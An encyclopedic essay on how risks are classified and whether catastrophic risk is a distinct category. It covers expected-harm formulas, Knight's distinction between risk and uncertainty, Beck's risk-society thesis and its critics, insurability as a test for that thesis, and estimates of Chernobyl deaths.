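# Typologies of risk and whether catastrophic risk is a distinct category

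## What risk, hazard and catastrophe mean, and what a typology is for

A typology of risk sorts possible sources of harm into kinds by stated criteria. Governments, insurers, engineers and sociologists use different typologies. An emergency agency may separate natural hazards from industrial ones, while an insurer cares more about how many claims could arrive at once. One long-running dispute is whether catastrophic risk, the possibility of a catastrophe, is a category of its own or just the most severe end of ordinary risk. Much of that dispute is about words, because people use "risk", "catastrophe" and "distinct category" in several senses each.

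### The basic terms

For a town on a river, the river is a hazard, something that could cause harm. Exposure is who and what the water can reach, which includes the houses on low ground but not those on the hill. Vulnerability is how badly the water would hurt them. A family with a car and an upper floor is less vulnerable than an old man living alone in a basement flat next door. Risk is the possibility of harm that results from all three, so the town can lower its risk without changing the river, by building uphill or by arranging for someone to fetch the man in the basement. The UN General Assembly's *Report of the open-ended intergovernmental expert working group on indicators and terminology* (2016), which supplies the vocabulary of international disaster policy, defines disaster risk using the same parts and adds capacity, the strengths and resources a community can use to cope.

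Disaster researchers distinguish disasters from catastrophes. If a river floods a town's low streets and drives out two hundred families, but the fire station and hospital keep working and the next town sends boats, that is a disaster. If the water also takes out the fire station and hospital, and the next town is flooded too, it is a catastrophe. The sociologist E. L. Quarantelli draws this distinction in *Catastrophes Are Different from Disasters*, an essay the US Social Science Research Council published after Hurricane Katrina. The UN defines "disaster" more broadly, as a serious disruption at any scale, whether or not the community can cope alone.

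Outside disaster research, "catastrophe" usually means harm above some stated size, and authors set very different thresholds. An event can easily fit one sense of the word and not the other. A flood could knock out every emergency service in a village of three hundred people, and a bad influenza season could kill hundreds of thousands of people worldwide without shutting down emergency services.

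"Risk" has even more senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five common ones: an unwanted event that may or may not happen, the cause of such an event, its probability, its expected size, and the situation of deciding with known probabilities. The sociologist Ulrich Beck added a narrower sense, tied to dangers that modernisation creates.

### Expected harm and what it leaves out

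The standard technical sense is a number:

risk = probability × harm

If a flood that would kill five people has a 1 in 50 chance of happening in any year, the risk is 0.1 deaths a year. Where several outcomes are possible, the analyst multiplies each harm by its probability and adds up the results to get the expected value. This is an average over many imagined years, and any single year may look nothing like it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this use of "risk" entered risk analysis with the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, a US assessment of nuclear accidents, and some analysts now regard it as the only correct one. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the basis for many product-safety standards, uses a slightly looser definition, a "combination" of the probability of harm and its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies that definition to AI.

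Multiplying probability by consequence gives a single number that lets a town compare a levee with a new ambulance. But it discards information, most obviously whether the danger is a likely small loss or an unlikely large one. *Risk Quantization by Magnitude and Propensity* (2021) compares a loss of 1,000 that has a probability of 0.1 with a loss of 200 that has a probability of 0.5. The product is 100 in both cases. This is why Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, called "probability times consequence" misleading. They asked three questions instead: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? The answers form a list of scenarios, each with a probability and an amount of damage. Arranged by severity, the list yields a risk curve, which shows the probability of suffering at least a given level of damage. Expected harm is the area under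 the curve, so very different curves can have the same expected harm. Kaplan and Garrick also add an entry for scenarios that nobody has thought of, so that the analyst has to give them a probability instead of implicitly setting it to zero.

The formula also leaves out who bears the harm and whether they agreed to it. Suppose one option exposes a single person to a 0.9 probability of death, and another exposes each of a hundred people to a probability of 0.01. The first option has 0.9 expected deaths and the second has 1, so a rule that minimises expected deaths picks the first, even though it concentrates the risk on one identifiable person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this case as an objection to the rule. It also objects more generally that intention, consent and the distribution of benefits matter morally but are not properties of outcomes, so multiplying outcomes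 by their probabilities leaves them out.

### Measurable risk and uncertainty

A further omission is how well the probability is known. The economist Frank Knight made this central to his theory of profit. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he reserved "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, and used "uncertainty" for cases where they do not, usually because the situation is so nearly unique that no such group exists.

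*Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* bases its distinction between risk and uncertainty on how people arrive at probabilities. We can work out by reasoning alone that a fair die has a one-in-six chance of landing on any given face. An insurer can't work out the chance of a house fire that way, but can estimate it by counting fires among thousands of roughly similar houses. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory has only his judgment, because there are too few comparable decisions to count. The difference matters in practice because an insurer can pool losses. An insurer who knows that about one house in a thousand burns each year can treat the losses as a fixed cost, like rent, which the manufacturer can't do with his one factory.

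Knight himself acknowledged that the line between risk and uncertainty is not sharp. He found every gradation between well-matched groups of fire risks and a wholly unique judgment, and he thought that for someone facing a single isolated case it made no practical difference whether the uncertainty was measurable. Strictly, only textbook dice and coins have known probabilities, so describing any real decision as "under risk" is a simplification. Kaplan and Garrick go further, arguing that when data are short there is "nothing else one can do but use probability". They treat a probability as a degree of confidence, which one can calibrate against, for example, the chance of drawing a ticket numbered 632 or lower from a basket of a thousand.

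Critics of Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty are probably right that one can assign a probability to anything. All that remains of the distinction is that a probability estimated from ten thousand house fires deserves more trust than one based on opinion, and an insurer can build a business only on the first kind.

### Three ways to sort risks

Analysts can classify a flood by its origin, size or other traits. A flood after heavy rain is natural in origin, and one after a dam failure is technological. If the banks gave way because two authorities had spent years disputing who should maintain them, one might call the risk societal. The UN General Assembly distinguishes two kinds of disaster risk by the size of the events. Extensive risk comes from frequent, mild and mostly local events, and intensive risk comes from severe, less frequent ones. Other traits include how suddenly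 the harm arrives, how long after its cause it appears, whether it is reversible, and how well people understand it.

Working lists tend to mix these bases. *Communication in disasters to support families with children with medical complexity* reports five factors in formal disaster typologies: natural or human cause, duration, degree of personal impact, potential for occurrence, and control over future impact. Cause is an origin, impact is a size, duration and control are traits, and potential for occurrence is another name for probability. Mixing bases is fine, but the choice of criteria affects which events get studied. Charles Fritz, a pioneer of disaster research, defined a disaster as an event "concentrated in time and space". As *Disasters without Borders* points out, this definition confined the field to rapid, local events, which leaves out droughts and slow epidemics.

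Knight argued that no grouping is right in itself. Things that are alike in one respect differ in others, so people group them by whichever shared property matters for their purpose, and the grouping is useful when it lets them infer a hidden similarity from a visible one. Quarantelli applied a practical version of this test to his own categories in *Emergencies, Disasters and Catastrophes Are Different Phenomena*, where he wrote that the differences between them "should make a difference in the planning and management" of a crisis.

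A class of risks is useful if membership predicts something beyond the definition, or if it calls for different action. Speed of onset calls for different action, since a siren helps against a flash flood but not against rising seas. Extensive risk is also a useful class, because the UN terminology links it with poverty, urbanisation and environmental degradation, which helps a government know where to look for it. Sorting floods by the day of the week would be clear but not useful, because it would do neither.

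### Two risks with the same expected toll

"Catastrophic risk" has to meet the same test, and a pair of invented risks helps to show what would count as meeting it. Risk A kills 100 people every year with certainty; the only thing in doubt is who. Risk B has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing one million people, and otherwise kills nobody. The expected toll of each is 100 deaths a year. Assuming that B's chance is independent from year to year, the rest of the picture looks like this:

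| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year | 100 | 100 |
| Possible tolls in one year | 100 | 0 or 1,000,000 |
| Standard deviation of the yearly toll (its typical spread around the average) | 0 | about 10,000 |
| Chance of a century without deaths | none | about 99% |
| Deaths over a century | 10,000 | most likely 0; about a 1% chance of a million or more |

The claim that B belongs to a distinct category could mean at least four things, and it might be true in one sense but false in the others.

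One is that nobody can calculate or insure such a risk. The thought experiment assumes a known probability for B, but it is hard to see where that figure would come from in practice. Deaths from A can be counted every year. For B, the chance of a century without the event is about 90% if the true yearly chance is 1 in 1,000, 99% if it is 1 in 10,000, and 99.9% if it is 1 in 100,000. Observing such a century therefore barely helps to distinguish between expected tolls of 1,000, 100 and 10 deaths a year.

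The figure would have to come from theory, and theories can be wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) shows formally that the total probability of a disaster includes the chance that the safety argument is flawed multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is. For B, a 1 in 100 chance of a flaw and a 1 in 100 yearly chance of the event given the flaw would nearly double the estimate. The paper applies this to the hypothetical possibility that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, could destroy the world. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. *Probing the Improbable* finds no substantive argument for a figure that low.

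A risk can be hard to insure even when its probability is known exactly. An insurer that covered B would collect enough each year to pay for 100 deaths. After fifty years, ignoring interest, it could pay for 5,000, but a million claims might then arrive together. Pooling would work if there were thousands of independent risks like B, but there may be only one. Reinsurance and catastrophe bonds (whose investors lose their money if a specified event occurs) increase the losses that can be covered, so whether a risk is "uninsurable" depends partly on how much capital is available.

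Another claim is that catastrophes disable response, which is Quarantelli's sense of the word. B's definition doesn't settle whether an event does this. A million deaths in one metropolitan region would presumably include many of its doctors, police and officials, while the same number spread over a continent and a year might leave every institution working. Whether an event is a catastrophe in this sense therefore depends on where people die and who they are, as well as how many.

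A third possibility is that catastrophic harms follow different statistics. With A, last year's toll perfectly predicts this year's. With B, the average annual toll over a century is usually zero, but it is 10,000 in a century with one event, so the historical average is almost never near the true value of 100. Researchers use the related term "heavy-tailed" for distributions in which extreme events are common enough for a few of them to dominate the total harm. B is only a crude stand-in for such a distribution, because its event has one possible size and its toll cannot exceed a million. The statistical claim is about whole families of events, such as earthquakes or wars, and whether the largest events in a family fit the same pattern as the small ones.

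Lastly, the claim may be that catastrophic risks need a different decision rule. If the same money would eliminate either A or B, minimising expected deaths gives no reason to prefer one to the other, but many people would still have a preference. The rule also ranks a 1 in 100,000 chance of fifty deaths as better than a 1 in 1,000 chance of one death, because 0.0005 expected deaths is fewer than 0.001. It therefore rules out accepting slightly more expected deaths to avoid the larger accident. The usual defence of averaging is that a person can normally treat a gamble as one of many that will balance over a lifetime. Knight saw that this defence fails when a person's whole fortune or life is at stake.

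One can take B seriously without giving up expected harm. The physicist Adrian Kent showed how demanding the ordinary formula can be in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), which examined assurances that a collider at Brookhaven in New York would not destroy the Earth. One group had put the chance below 2 in 100 million over ten years and called this safe. Multiplied by the world's population, that bound still allows up to 120 expected deaths, and another group's most cautious bound allows 60,000. Kent stresses that these are upper limits, not estimates of the real danger. He counted only people then alive, and including future generations in the same formula would raise the totals enormously. Likewise, A and B are equal only if harm is limited to deaths in the year of the event.

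## Natural hazards and manufactured risks in risk-society theory

The sociologists who made "risk" a central term of social theory classified dangers by origin. They argued that people once mainly feared natural hazards but now mainly fear dangers created by their own science and industry. Beck's *Risk Society* (1992), first published in German in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl nuclear accident, gives the fullest version of this argument. According to the book, conflicts in wealthy industrial countries over who gets the wealth were giving way to conflicts over who bears the dangers of producing it.

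### Three periods

Beck describes these periods across several books, and Mythen's *Ulrich Beck* (2004) gives the clearest summary. In pre-industrial society the typical dangers were drought, famine and plague, which people attributed to gods, demons or nature. Industrial society, covering roughly the first two thirds of the twentieth century, added man-made dangers such as smoking, drinking and injuries at work. These were common enough to count, so insurers could price them, and courts could often hold someone responsible. From the 1970s onwards, in what Beck calls risk society, nuclear, chemical and genetic technologies created dangers that insurance and liability law could not handle. The older dangers remained, and a worker who lost a finger in a press in 1980 could still collect compensation.

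Beck dates the risk society loosely. He wrote that West Germany had been in transition since the early 1970s "at the latest", and on the same page that "we do not yet live in a risk society". Mythen objects that Beck shifts between periods without properly explaining what separates them, and that he says little about how people assessed risk before industry. The theory also combines the claim that some dangers are new in kind with the claim that they have changed society. Nuclear accidents could be a new kind of danger even if they have not changed society very much.

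### Valparaíso and Chernobyl

*Living Dangerously* (Mythen, 2001) illustrates what Beck thinks has changed by comparing the 1906 earthquake in the Chilean port of Valparaíso, which killed thousands of people, with the 1986 reactor explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The earthquake injured people who lived near the epicentre, most of them at once. Chernobyl's emergency plans covered a radius of 25 kilometres, but the fallout crossed Europe, and a decade later scientists were still finding dangerous levels of radioactive caesium in the soil of Cumbria, in north-west England. Beck remarked that some of the people Chernobyl would injure had not yet been born. The two disasters also differ in who could be blamed. The earthquake did not result from anyone's decision, whereas engineers designed the reactor, officials approved it and operators were running a test on it when it exploded.

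In 2005 a group of UN agencies and governments estimated that up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to Chernobyl's radiation might eventually die from it. That is close to the usual estimates of the death toll in Valparaíso, so the contrast doesn't show that the modern disaster was bigger. But officials in Valparaíso could count bodies, while Chernobyl's later deaths have to be estimated from models, because a doctor usually can't tell a cancer caused by fallout from one that would have occurred anyway.

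### What Beck thinks is new about global risks

In a lecture at the London School of Economics, *Living in the world risk society* (2006), Beck reduced what is new about manufactured risks to three features. The first is delocalisation, which means that neither the causes nor the consequences stay in one place. He divided it into three levels. At the spatial level, climate change crosses borders. At the temporal level, nuclear waste may cause harm long after it is buried. At the social level, the chains of cause and effect in a financial crisis are so long that nobody can reliably say who caused whose loss.

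In *Interview with Ulrich Beck* (2003), by Yates and Beck, Beck illustrated the temporal level with the story of a commission that the US Congress had asked to design a warning for a nuclear waste store. People living 10,000 years from now had to be able to understand it. The members studied Stonehenge, the pyramids and the reception of Homer and the Bible, but none of these went back more than a few thousand years.

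The second feature is that nobody can calculate the consequences. Beck's example is the refrigerant gases known as CFCs. It took chemists about forty-five years to suggest that the gases were destroying the ozone layer. Someone assessing CFCs in 1930 would have asked whether they were poisonous or flammable, but had no reason to ask about the upper atmosphere. This harm would have belonged under Kaplan and Garrick's extra entry for unforeseen scenarios, but an analyst in 1930 would have had no basis for choosing its value. Beck adds that people disagree about what counts as harm, which more data would not settle.

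Finally, the harm cannot be compensated. Industrial society accepted accidents partly because someone could pay the victims, but no payment reverses a change in the climate. Beck follows the French scholar François Ewald in arguing that compensation then gives way to precaution, including precaution against dangers that nobody has shown to exist. Beck recognised that this is troubling and cites the Iraq War, which governments fought at least partly to stop terrorists from obtaining weapons of mass destruction, without knowing how likely that was. A decision to do nothing would also have rested on ignorance. The impossibility of compensation therefore explains why governments feel they have to act, but it doesn't help them decide which imagined catastrophe to act on.

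### The worst imaginable accident, and the intended one

In his earlier books, Beck approaches the same idea through the "worst imaginable accident", one so large that no fire brigade, hospital or insurer could deal with it. According to Mythen, his usual examples are nuclear power, environmental destruction and genetic technology. Beck's phrase for an accident that nothing could contain probably comes from German reactor engineering, where a similar term means the largest accident that a plant's safety systems must be able to contain.

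Engineers usually make technology safer by learning from its failures. When a bridge falls, they find out why and build the next one differently. They cannot rely on this method for nuclear reactors, because they can fully test the safety of a design only after building it, and the accident they would learn most from would do too much harm to be acceptable.

"Imaginable" is a weak criterion for defining a category. People can imagine a catastrophic outcome for almost any technology, and some physicists had to consider whether a particle collider might destroy the Earth. The term does not distinguish an outcome with a known physical mechanism from one that nobody can quite rule out, which is one reason critics accuse Beck of treating all risks as total catastrophes.

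After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Beck also had to account for people who intend catastrophe. His 2006 lecture separates ecological and financial dangers, which are side effects, from terrorism, where the catastrophe is the aim. Beck says that in terrorism the deliberate exploitation of a society's vulnerability "replaces the principle of chance and accident".

This division affects how risks can be predicted and prevented. Guarding one building may lead attackers to choose another, whereas reinforcing a building does not make an earthquake more likely to hit the next one. Because attackers adapt to defences and also read the records of past attacks, those records are a poor guide to future ones. However, police can prevent an attack by arresting the bomber beforehand, an option that does not exist for side effects. Armies have long caused intended catastrophes by destroying cities,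 but modern technology allows a handful of people to cause one with equipment that others built for peaceful use, such as passenger aircraft.

### External risk, manufactured risk and danger

The British sociologist Anthony Giddens drew a simpler distinction. In an interview with the online magazine Edge, he described a shift from external risk, which comes from nature as famines, floods, earthquakes or bad harvests, to manufactured risk, which comes from "what we've done to nature". He dated the shift to roughly the last fifty years and linked it to the end of nature, by which he meant, in a passage quoted by EBSCO, that human intervention has left few parts of the physical world untouched. If that is right, fewer and fewer risks are purely external. A drought that greenhouse gases made more likely is not, and on a strict reading of Giddens, hardly any weather disaster today would count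 as external. The distinction would then describe a historical change but would no longer be useful for classifying present-day risks.

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann asked whether people attribute a possible loss to a decision, and paid little attention to whether the hazard was natural. For him, someone takes a risk if the loss would follow from his own decision, and faces a danger if it would come from outside, including from other people's decisions. A man who knowingly builds on a flood plain takes a risk, while his small daughter is in danger from the same river. Knowledge can turn danger into risk, because staying at home becomes a decision once there are flood warnings and a bus out of town. The historian Karin Zachmann similarly writes in *Risk in Historical Perspective* that the modern idea of risk presupposes accountable people or institutions making decisions under uncertainty.

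The three divisions put the same events in different places:

| Event | Side effect or intended? | External or manufactured? | Risk or danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake on a fault that nobody knew about | neither | external | danger for everyone |
| Earthquake in a town where a developer ignored warnings | neither, though the weak buildings are a side effect of saving money | external, made worse by construction | risk for the developer, danger for the tenants |
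| Reactor accident | side effect | manufactured | risk for the owner, danger for farmers downwind |
| Bomb in a railway station | intended | manufactured | risk for officials who chose light security, danger for passengers |
| Financial crash | side effect | manufactured | risk for the banks that gambled, danger for a shop assistant who loses her job |

Giddens's division gives each event one label, sometimes a mixed one. Luhmann's can label the same event differently for different people, which helps to explain why disputes over technology are so bitter. The owner of a chemical plant sees it as a gamble with known benefits, while the neighbours see it as something he is doing to them. Beck agrees with Luhmann that risk presupposes human decisions, but he usually means the decisions of a whole society, so his division is less useful than Luhmann's for deciding who should have a veto. It is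 more useful for deciding whether a case calls for a safety inspection or a criminal investigation.

### Plague, pesticides and acid fumes

The Black Death had all three of Beck's features, yet plague is a standard example of a pre-industrial hazard. It reached Sicily by ship in 1347 and killed at least a third of the people in Europe within about five years. It crossed borders, nobody could calculate its course, and nobody could have compensated the survivors. Plague falls outside risk society only because nobody's decisions produced it, although merchants' decisions certainly helped to spread it. The distinction between natural hazards and manufactured risks therefore depends on origin, and the three features describe the worst cases of both.

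There are also recent industrial disasters that stayed mostly local. In 1984 gas from a pesticide plant in the Indian city of Bhopal killed thousands of people, nearly all of whom lived nearby. *Risk and the New Modernity*, a review of Beck's book, reports that he used Bhopal and the sale of pesticides to poor countries as examples of how rich countries export risk. It also reports that he thought the harm eventually returns, for instance in cheap imported food contaminated with Western pesticides. This may be true of the pesticide trade, but the gas at Bhopal stayed mostly near the plant.

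Beck doesn't say how many of the three levels a risk has to meet. A defender could argue that Bhopal was delocalised socially, because the plant belonged to an American company's subsidiary, and in time, because survivors were ill for decades, though not in space. But if one level is enough, a collapsed coal mine with foreign shareholders might qualify.

The historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz tested the theory against nineteenth-century France in *Beck Back in the 19th Century* (2007) and showed that people were already arguing about technological risks they thought nobody could calculate. When smallpox vaccination arrived around 1800, the physician Marcus Herz said that even 100,000 trials could not settle whether it was safe, because its long-term effects were unknown. He wanted doctors to stop vaccinating and spend eight or ten years observing the people they had already vaccinated. In 1842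 a locomotive's axle broke on the line between Paris and Versailles, causing France's first railway disaster. At the trial, experts contradicted one another so thoroughly that the court could not establish guilt, and the victims received no compensation. This is very close to what Beck calls "organised irresponsibility", where everyone contributes to a harm and nobody is liable for it.

Fressoz's evidence also makes Giddens's dating look too late. After several bad winters in the 1820s, French ultra-royalists blamed the previous liberal government for mismanaging the forests, and the interior minister ordered a national inquiry into trees and weather. In 1855 the lawyer Eugène Huzar published a book on how science might end the world. He predicted that within a century or two factories, railways and steamships would emit billions of tons of carbon dioxide, and that this might disturb "the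 world's harmony". The book had gone through three editions by 1865.

The most awkward French case for Beck and Ewald is that of the alkali works around Marseilles, whose acid fumes ruined vines and olive trees for miles. In 1826 a court in Aix accepted that landowners had suffered "moral damage" as well as lost crops, and large landlords could then receive up to 80,000 francs. Pollution became so expensive that one manufacturer dug half-mile tunnels through the chalk hills to trap the acid, though the tunnels lasted only as long as the neighbours were prepared to sue. Here the cost of compensation led to prevention, whereas Ewald expects prevention to take over where compensation fails.

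The case also shows that courts will put a price on losses that money can't undo, as they do whenever they award damages for a death. "Cannot be compensated" therefore needs a narrower meaning if it is to define a special class of risks. It could mean that the losses exceed what anyone could pay, or that nobody would be left to receive the money.

Fressoz's cases are mostly evidence of what people feared and argued over, and some of the fears were wrong, such as the fear that vaccination would ruin the human constitution. Nuclear weapons and greenhouse gases can do damage on a scale that no alkali works could match, so the reach of the hazards has grown even though the arguments about them are old. This difference in physical capacity is easier to defend than Beck's claim that a new kind of society began in the 1970s.

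### Does insurance mark the boundary?

Beck treated the failure of private insurance as a sign that a society had left the industrial period, and he wrote that nuclear plants "are not privately insured or insurable". This test is attractive because an outsider can check it without relying on the engineers or the protesters. An insurer has money at stake and so has a reason to be honest about the danger.

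Opponents of a technology were already arguing in the 1820s that its risks were uninsurable. According to Fressoz, a company planned a gasholder in Paris with a capacity of 200,000 cubic feet, ten times that of the largest one in London. The experts admitted that an explosion would be disastrous for the neighbourhood but said it was practically impossible. The opponents replied that the real risk was unknown, and that insurers would therefore cover neither the gasholder nor the houses around it. The government let the project go ahead under strict technical rules. If uninsurability marks the beginning of risk society, the opponents were describing that condition about 150 years before risk society is supposed to have begun.

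Beck's sentence is false as written for nuclear power. The US Price-Anderson Act has required reactor owners to buy private insurance since 1957, and large reactors now need about $500 million per site. If damage exceeds that, all the owners contribute to a common fund, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The law caps their liability at that total, and Congress decides what to do about any damage beyond it. Many other countries similarly hold the operator liable regardless of fault and require insurance, but only up to a limit.

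Insurance may cover only a small part of the losses from a large accident, as it did in Japan. Japanese law sets no limit on a nuclear operator's liability, but at the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011 it required financial cover of only 120 billion yen per site. Compensation payments have since passed 10 trillion yen, so the required cover amounts to about 1% of the total, and the operator could pay the rest only with the state's help. A weaker version of Beck's claim is therefore right, namely that private insurers will cover the first part of the losses from a nuclear disaster and the state or the victims will bear the rest.

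Terrorism fits the test even less well, because its insurability has changed within a few years. US insurers had sold "all perils" policies for seven decades without excluding terrorism, according to *Terrorism Losses and All* (2012), which attributes both this and the later exclusions to how insurers behave. They changed their position after paying out about $40 billion for September 11. *Terrorism Insurance 2005* (Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan 2005) reports that insurers called large-scale terrorism uninsurable by the private sector alone, and that in October 2001 an industry body asked every state for permission to exclude it.

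Some cover was still available, but it was expensive. In one case from the same article, insurers offered only $150 million of cover for $6.9 million a year. At that rate, a buyer would break even only if attacks destroyed the full insured amount about once every 22 years. The premium presumably reflects fear and a shortage of capital as well as estimates of the danger.

Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, under which the federal government shares insured losses with private insurers. The Act was meant to be temporary, but Congress has repeatedly extended it. In *The 'Becoming' Insurable of Terrorism Risk in the US*, Bougen shows legislators and lobbyists arguing over all three of Beck's features in the hearings. In 2004 a consumer advocate told the Senate that insurers could make imprecise predictions and were already doing so. A year later the head of an insurers'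 association told the House that nobody knew where, when or how often attacks would happen, or what they would cost. Both could be right, since an insurer can write a policy on a bad estimate if the premium is high enough. Bougen also notes that private terrorism cover was on sale by October 2001, a year before the Act. By Beck's test, American office buildings would have entered risk society that September and begun to leave it within weeks.

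Uninsurability doesn't separate manufactured risks from natural ones either. Hurricanes and bombs can both bring an insurer many claims at once. Private insurers in the United States long avoided flood cover for homes, which is why the federal government has sold it since 1968. During the debates that Bougen describes, a congresswoman from Florida proposed a federal fund for natural catastrophes modelled on the terrorism scheme.

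*Catastrophe risk, insurance and terrorism* (2004), by the Canadian sociologists Richard Ericson and Aaron Doyle, examines how the insurance industry dealt with terrorism after 2001. Ericson and Doyle conclude that their findings challenge many of Beck's claims about what insurers can cover. But they also find that uncertainty may bring insurers windfall profits as well as catastrophic losses, and that insurers' decisions about it can create shortages of cover and exclude some customers. This weakens the idea of the insurer as a neutral witness. A company that calls a risk uninsurable may be describing the hazard accurately, or it may be negotiating over the price or hoping for government support.

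Bougen (2003), in *Catastrophe risk*, argues that new ways of financing catastrophes emerge where fears that a loss is uninsurable meet "the extremes of capitalist ingenuity". How much of a loss insurers will cover therefore depends on the law, the capital available and the state's willingness to pay, as well as on the hazard. This makes insurability a poor test of when a new kind of society began, but it still matters who would pay for the part of a loss that no insurer will cover.

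## The objection that Beck treats every risk as a total catastrophe

Beck's critics mostly accept that some manufactured risks are very large, but they object that he bases his account of all risk on the largest ones. The sociologist Alan Scott wrote in 2000 that Beck's theory puts every degree of danger "under the umbrella of total catastrophe". Mythen (2005) quotes this line in *From 'Goods' to 'Bads'?* and builds a longer argument on it. "Total catastrophe" here means harm that nobody could contain or repair, as in Beck's worst imaginable accident. This is a stronger sense of catastrophe than Quarantelli's, in which local services fail but help can still arrive from further away.

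### The argument step by step

Put together, Scott's and Mythen's remarks amount to this argument:

1. Beck's main evidence that society has entered a new period comes from a few extreme dangers, chiefly nuclear accidents, genetic technology and environmental destruction.
2. These dangers differ from one another, and most of the risks people face differ from all of them, in size, in probability and in how well anyone understands them.
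3. Beck nevertheless draws conclusions about risk in general, for example that experts can no longer calculate it and that money no longer protects people from it.
4. What is true of the extreme members of a class need not be true of the rest.
5. Beck's conclusions about risk in general therefore do not follow from his evidence.

A defender of Beck would probably deny that he treats every risk as a total catastrophe. In *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*, the opening chapter of *Risk Society*, Beck (1986) discusses lead in children, pesticides in breast milk and nitrates in groundwater, none of which could end civilisation. But in the same chapter he claims that the established way of calculating risk "collapses", and that "risk society is a catastrophic society". These conclusions fit only the worst of his examples, which are more varied than his critics allow.

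### Mythen's three complaints

Mythen complains that Beck lumps nuclear, genetic and environmental dangers together. The word "nuclear" alone covers a reactor accident that may kill thousands of people over decades, a bomb on a city that may kill a hundred thousand, and a war between large arsenals that could kill hundreds of millions. Mythen also blurred these differences when he summarised Beck's view in his 2001 thesis. He wrote that a single atomic explosion would be enough to annihilate civilisation, although governments have set off more than 2,000 nuclear devices since 1945.

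Environmental dangers also differ from nuclear ones in what people can do about them. No filter could have recovered the fallout from Chernobyl, but power stations can reduce their emissions. In his chapter, Beck asks which pollutant is bringing the forests their "final and eternal autumn", and wonders whether filters on power stations might prove useless. West Germany had ordered its large power stations to cut sulphur emissions in 1983. Emissions fell steeply over the following decade, and most of the forests survived.

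A related complaint is that Beck does not consistently distinguish risks that analysts can calculate, such as road crashes, from dangers that are only hypothetical, such as the escape of a harmful engineered gene. Since Beck emphasizes incalculability, one would expect him to separate the two, as Knight did. Mythen finds that he groups the catastrophic threats together and treats them as representative of all risk. Readers then can't tell which of his conclusions depend on ignorance about a risk and which depend on the scale of the harm. These can differ, since road crashes kill a great many people despite being well understood, and the hypothetical danger from particle colliders has killed nobody.

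Mythen also objects that Beck assumes public fear without evidence. Beck summed up industrial society in the cry "I am hungry!" and risk society in "I am afraid!", but did not ask people whether they were afraid. Mythen grants that surveys find widespread dread of nuclear technology, and that case studies of mad cow disease, pollution and genetically modified food found real worry. But people with these worries may still care about their wages.

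Poverty can also make people afraid. Mythen describes an electronics plant in the Scottish town of Galashiels that laid off a thousand workers. The layoffs can be seen as an example of risk, in which global markets have made every job insecure, or of class, in which the owners keep their profits and the workers lose their wages. Someone who lies awake worrying about the mortgage fears becoming poor, so both of Beck's cries apply to her.

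Later research gives some support to each side. *Pervasive Uncertainty in Second Modernity* reports that the most developed interview study of the subject found that people's responses to risk varied with gender, age, occupation, nationality and sexual identity, much more than a simple risk-society model assumes. In *Considering Risk*, Burgess, Wardman and Mythen blame part of the hostility to Beck on "simple misunderstanding and lazy misinterpretation" and dispute the charge that his work lacked empirical grounding, pointing to his later work on climate change. Mythen's co-authorship of that essay suggests that he had softened his view.

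### Does Beck misunderstand probability?

In *Against Beck*, Scott Campbell and Greg Currie (2006) defend the risk analysts whom Beck attacks. They argue that he distorts the use of probability, wrongly equates risk with the perception of risk and does not understand some basics of insurance. They also reject his view that it is wrong to allow "acceptable levels" of exposure to toxic chemicals.

Beck's opening chapter contains much that such critics can dispute. For example, he writes that, strictly speaking, actual accidents cannot refute a scientist's forecast of safety. This is true of a single accident, but enough accidents can refute a forecast. Suppose engineers put the chance of a meltdown at 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. With 400 reactors running for 25 years, they should expect one meltdown. If the forecast were right, the chance of ten or more would be about one in nine million,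 so ten meltdowns would in practice refute it.

Beck also writes that any accident probability, however small, is "too large when one accident means annihilation". He has just mentioned the opponents of nuclear power, and it is unclear whether this view is his or theirs. Taken literally, it means that a one-in-a-trillion chance is as unacceptable as a one-in-ten chance, so it gives no reason to choose the safer of two designs. It also doesn't describe reactors very well, since Chernobyl, the worst reactor accident so far, fell far short of annihilation.

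Beck has a better case on acceptable levels. Regulators often set limits one substance at a time, but people take in many substances at once from air, water, food and medicines, and amounts that are insignificant separately may be dangerous together. He adds that averages can hide people in danger. If one man eats two apples and another eats none, they have eaten one each on average. But these are objections to poor measurement. The remedy is to measure the total load in real people, starting with the most exposed, rather than to ban all exposure, which would close every well that contains a natural trace of arsenic.

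*On the critique of Beck's view on risk and risk analysis* (2012) revisits this dispute and points out that Campbell and Currie assume both that risk is a function of probability and harm and that a person can be wrong about it. If a probability is a degree of confidence, as Kaplan and Garrick hold, there may be no true probability of a meltdown for experts to know and the public to get wrong. This helps Beck, and the paper supports him on some points about belief and truth, but it still finds the case against him strong. That verdict seems right, because a degree of confidence has to respond to evidence in a way that fear does not. For example, a man who is terrified of flying can still believe that the plane will land.

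### Chernobyl, roads and dirty air

The problem with using catastrophes as the model for all risk becomes clearer when one compares Chernobyl, Beck's favourite example, with more common causes of death. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months of the explosion.

The usual way to estimate the later deaths is to multiply the number of people by their average dose and by the risk per unit of dose. Suppose 100 million people each receive one extra millisievert of radiation, less than half of what a person typically gets from natural sources in a year. By a common rule of thumb, each has a 1 in 20,000 chance of a fatal cancer as a result, which makes 5,000 deaths in all. Perhaps 20 million of them would die of cancer anyway, so no survey could detect the extra 5,000. The rule also assumes that risk stays proportional to dose even at very low doses, although much of the evidence comes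 from survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, many of whom received far higher doses all at once. The UN's scientific committee on radiation considers such estimates too uncertain and declines to give a total for the wider population.

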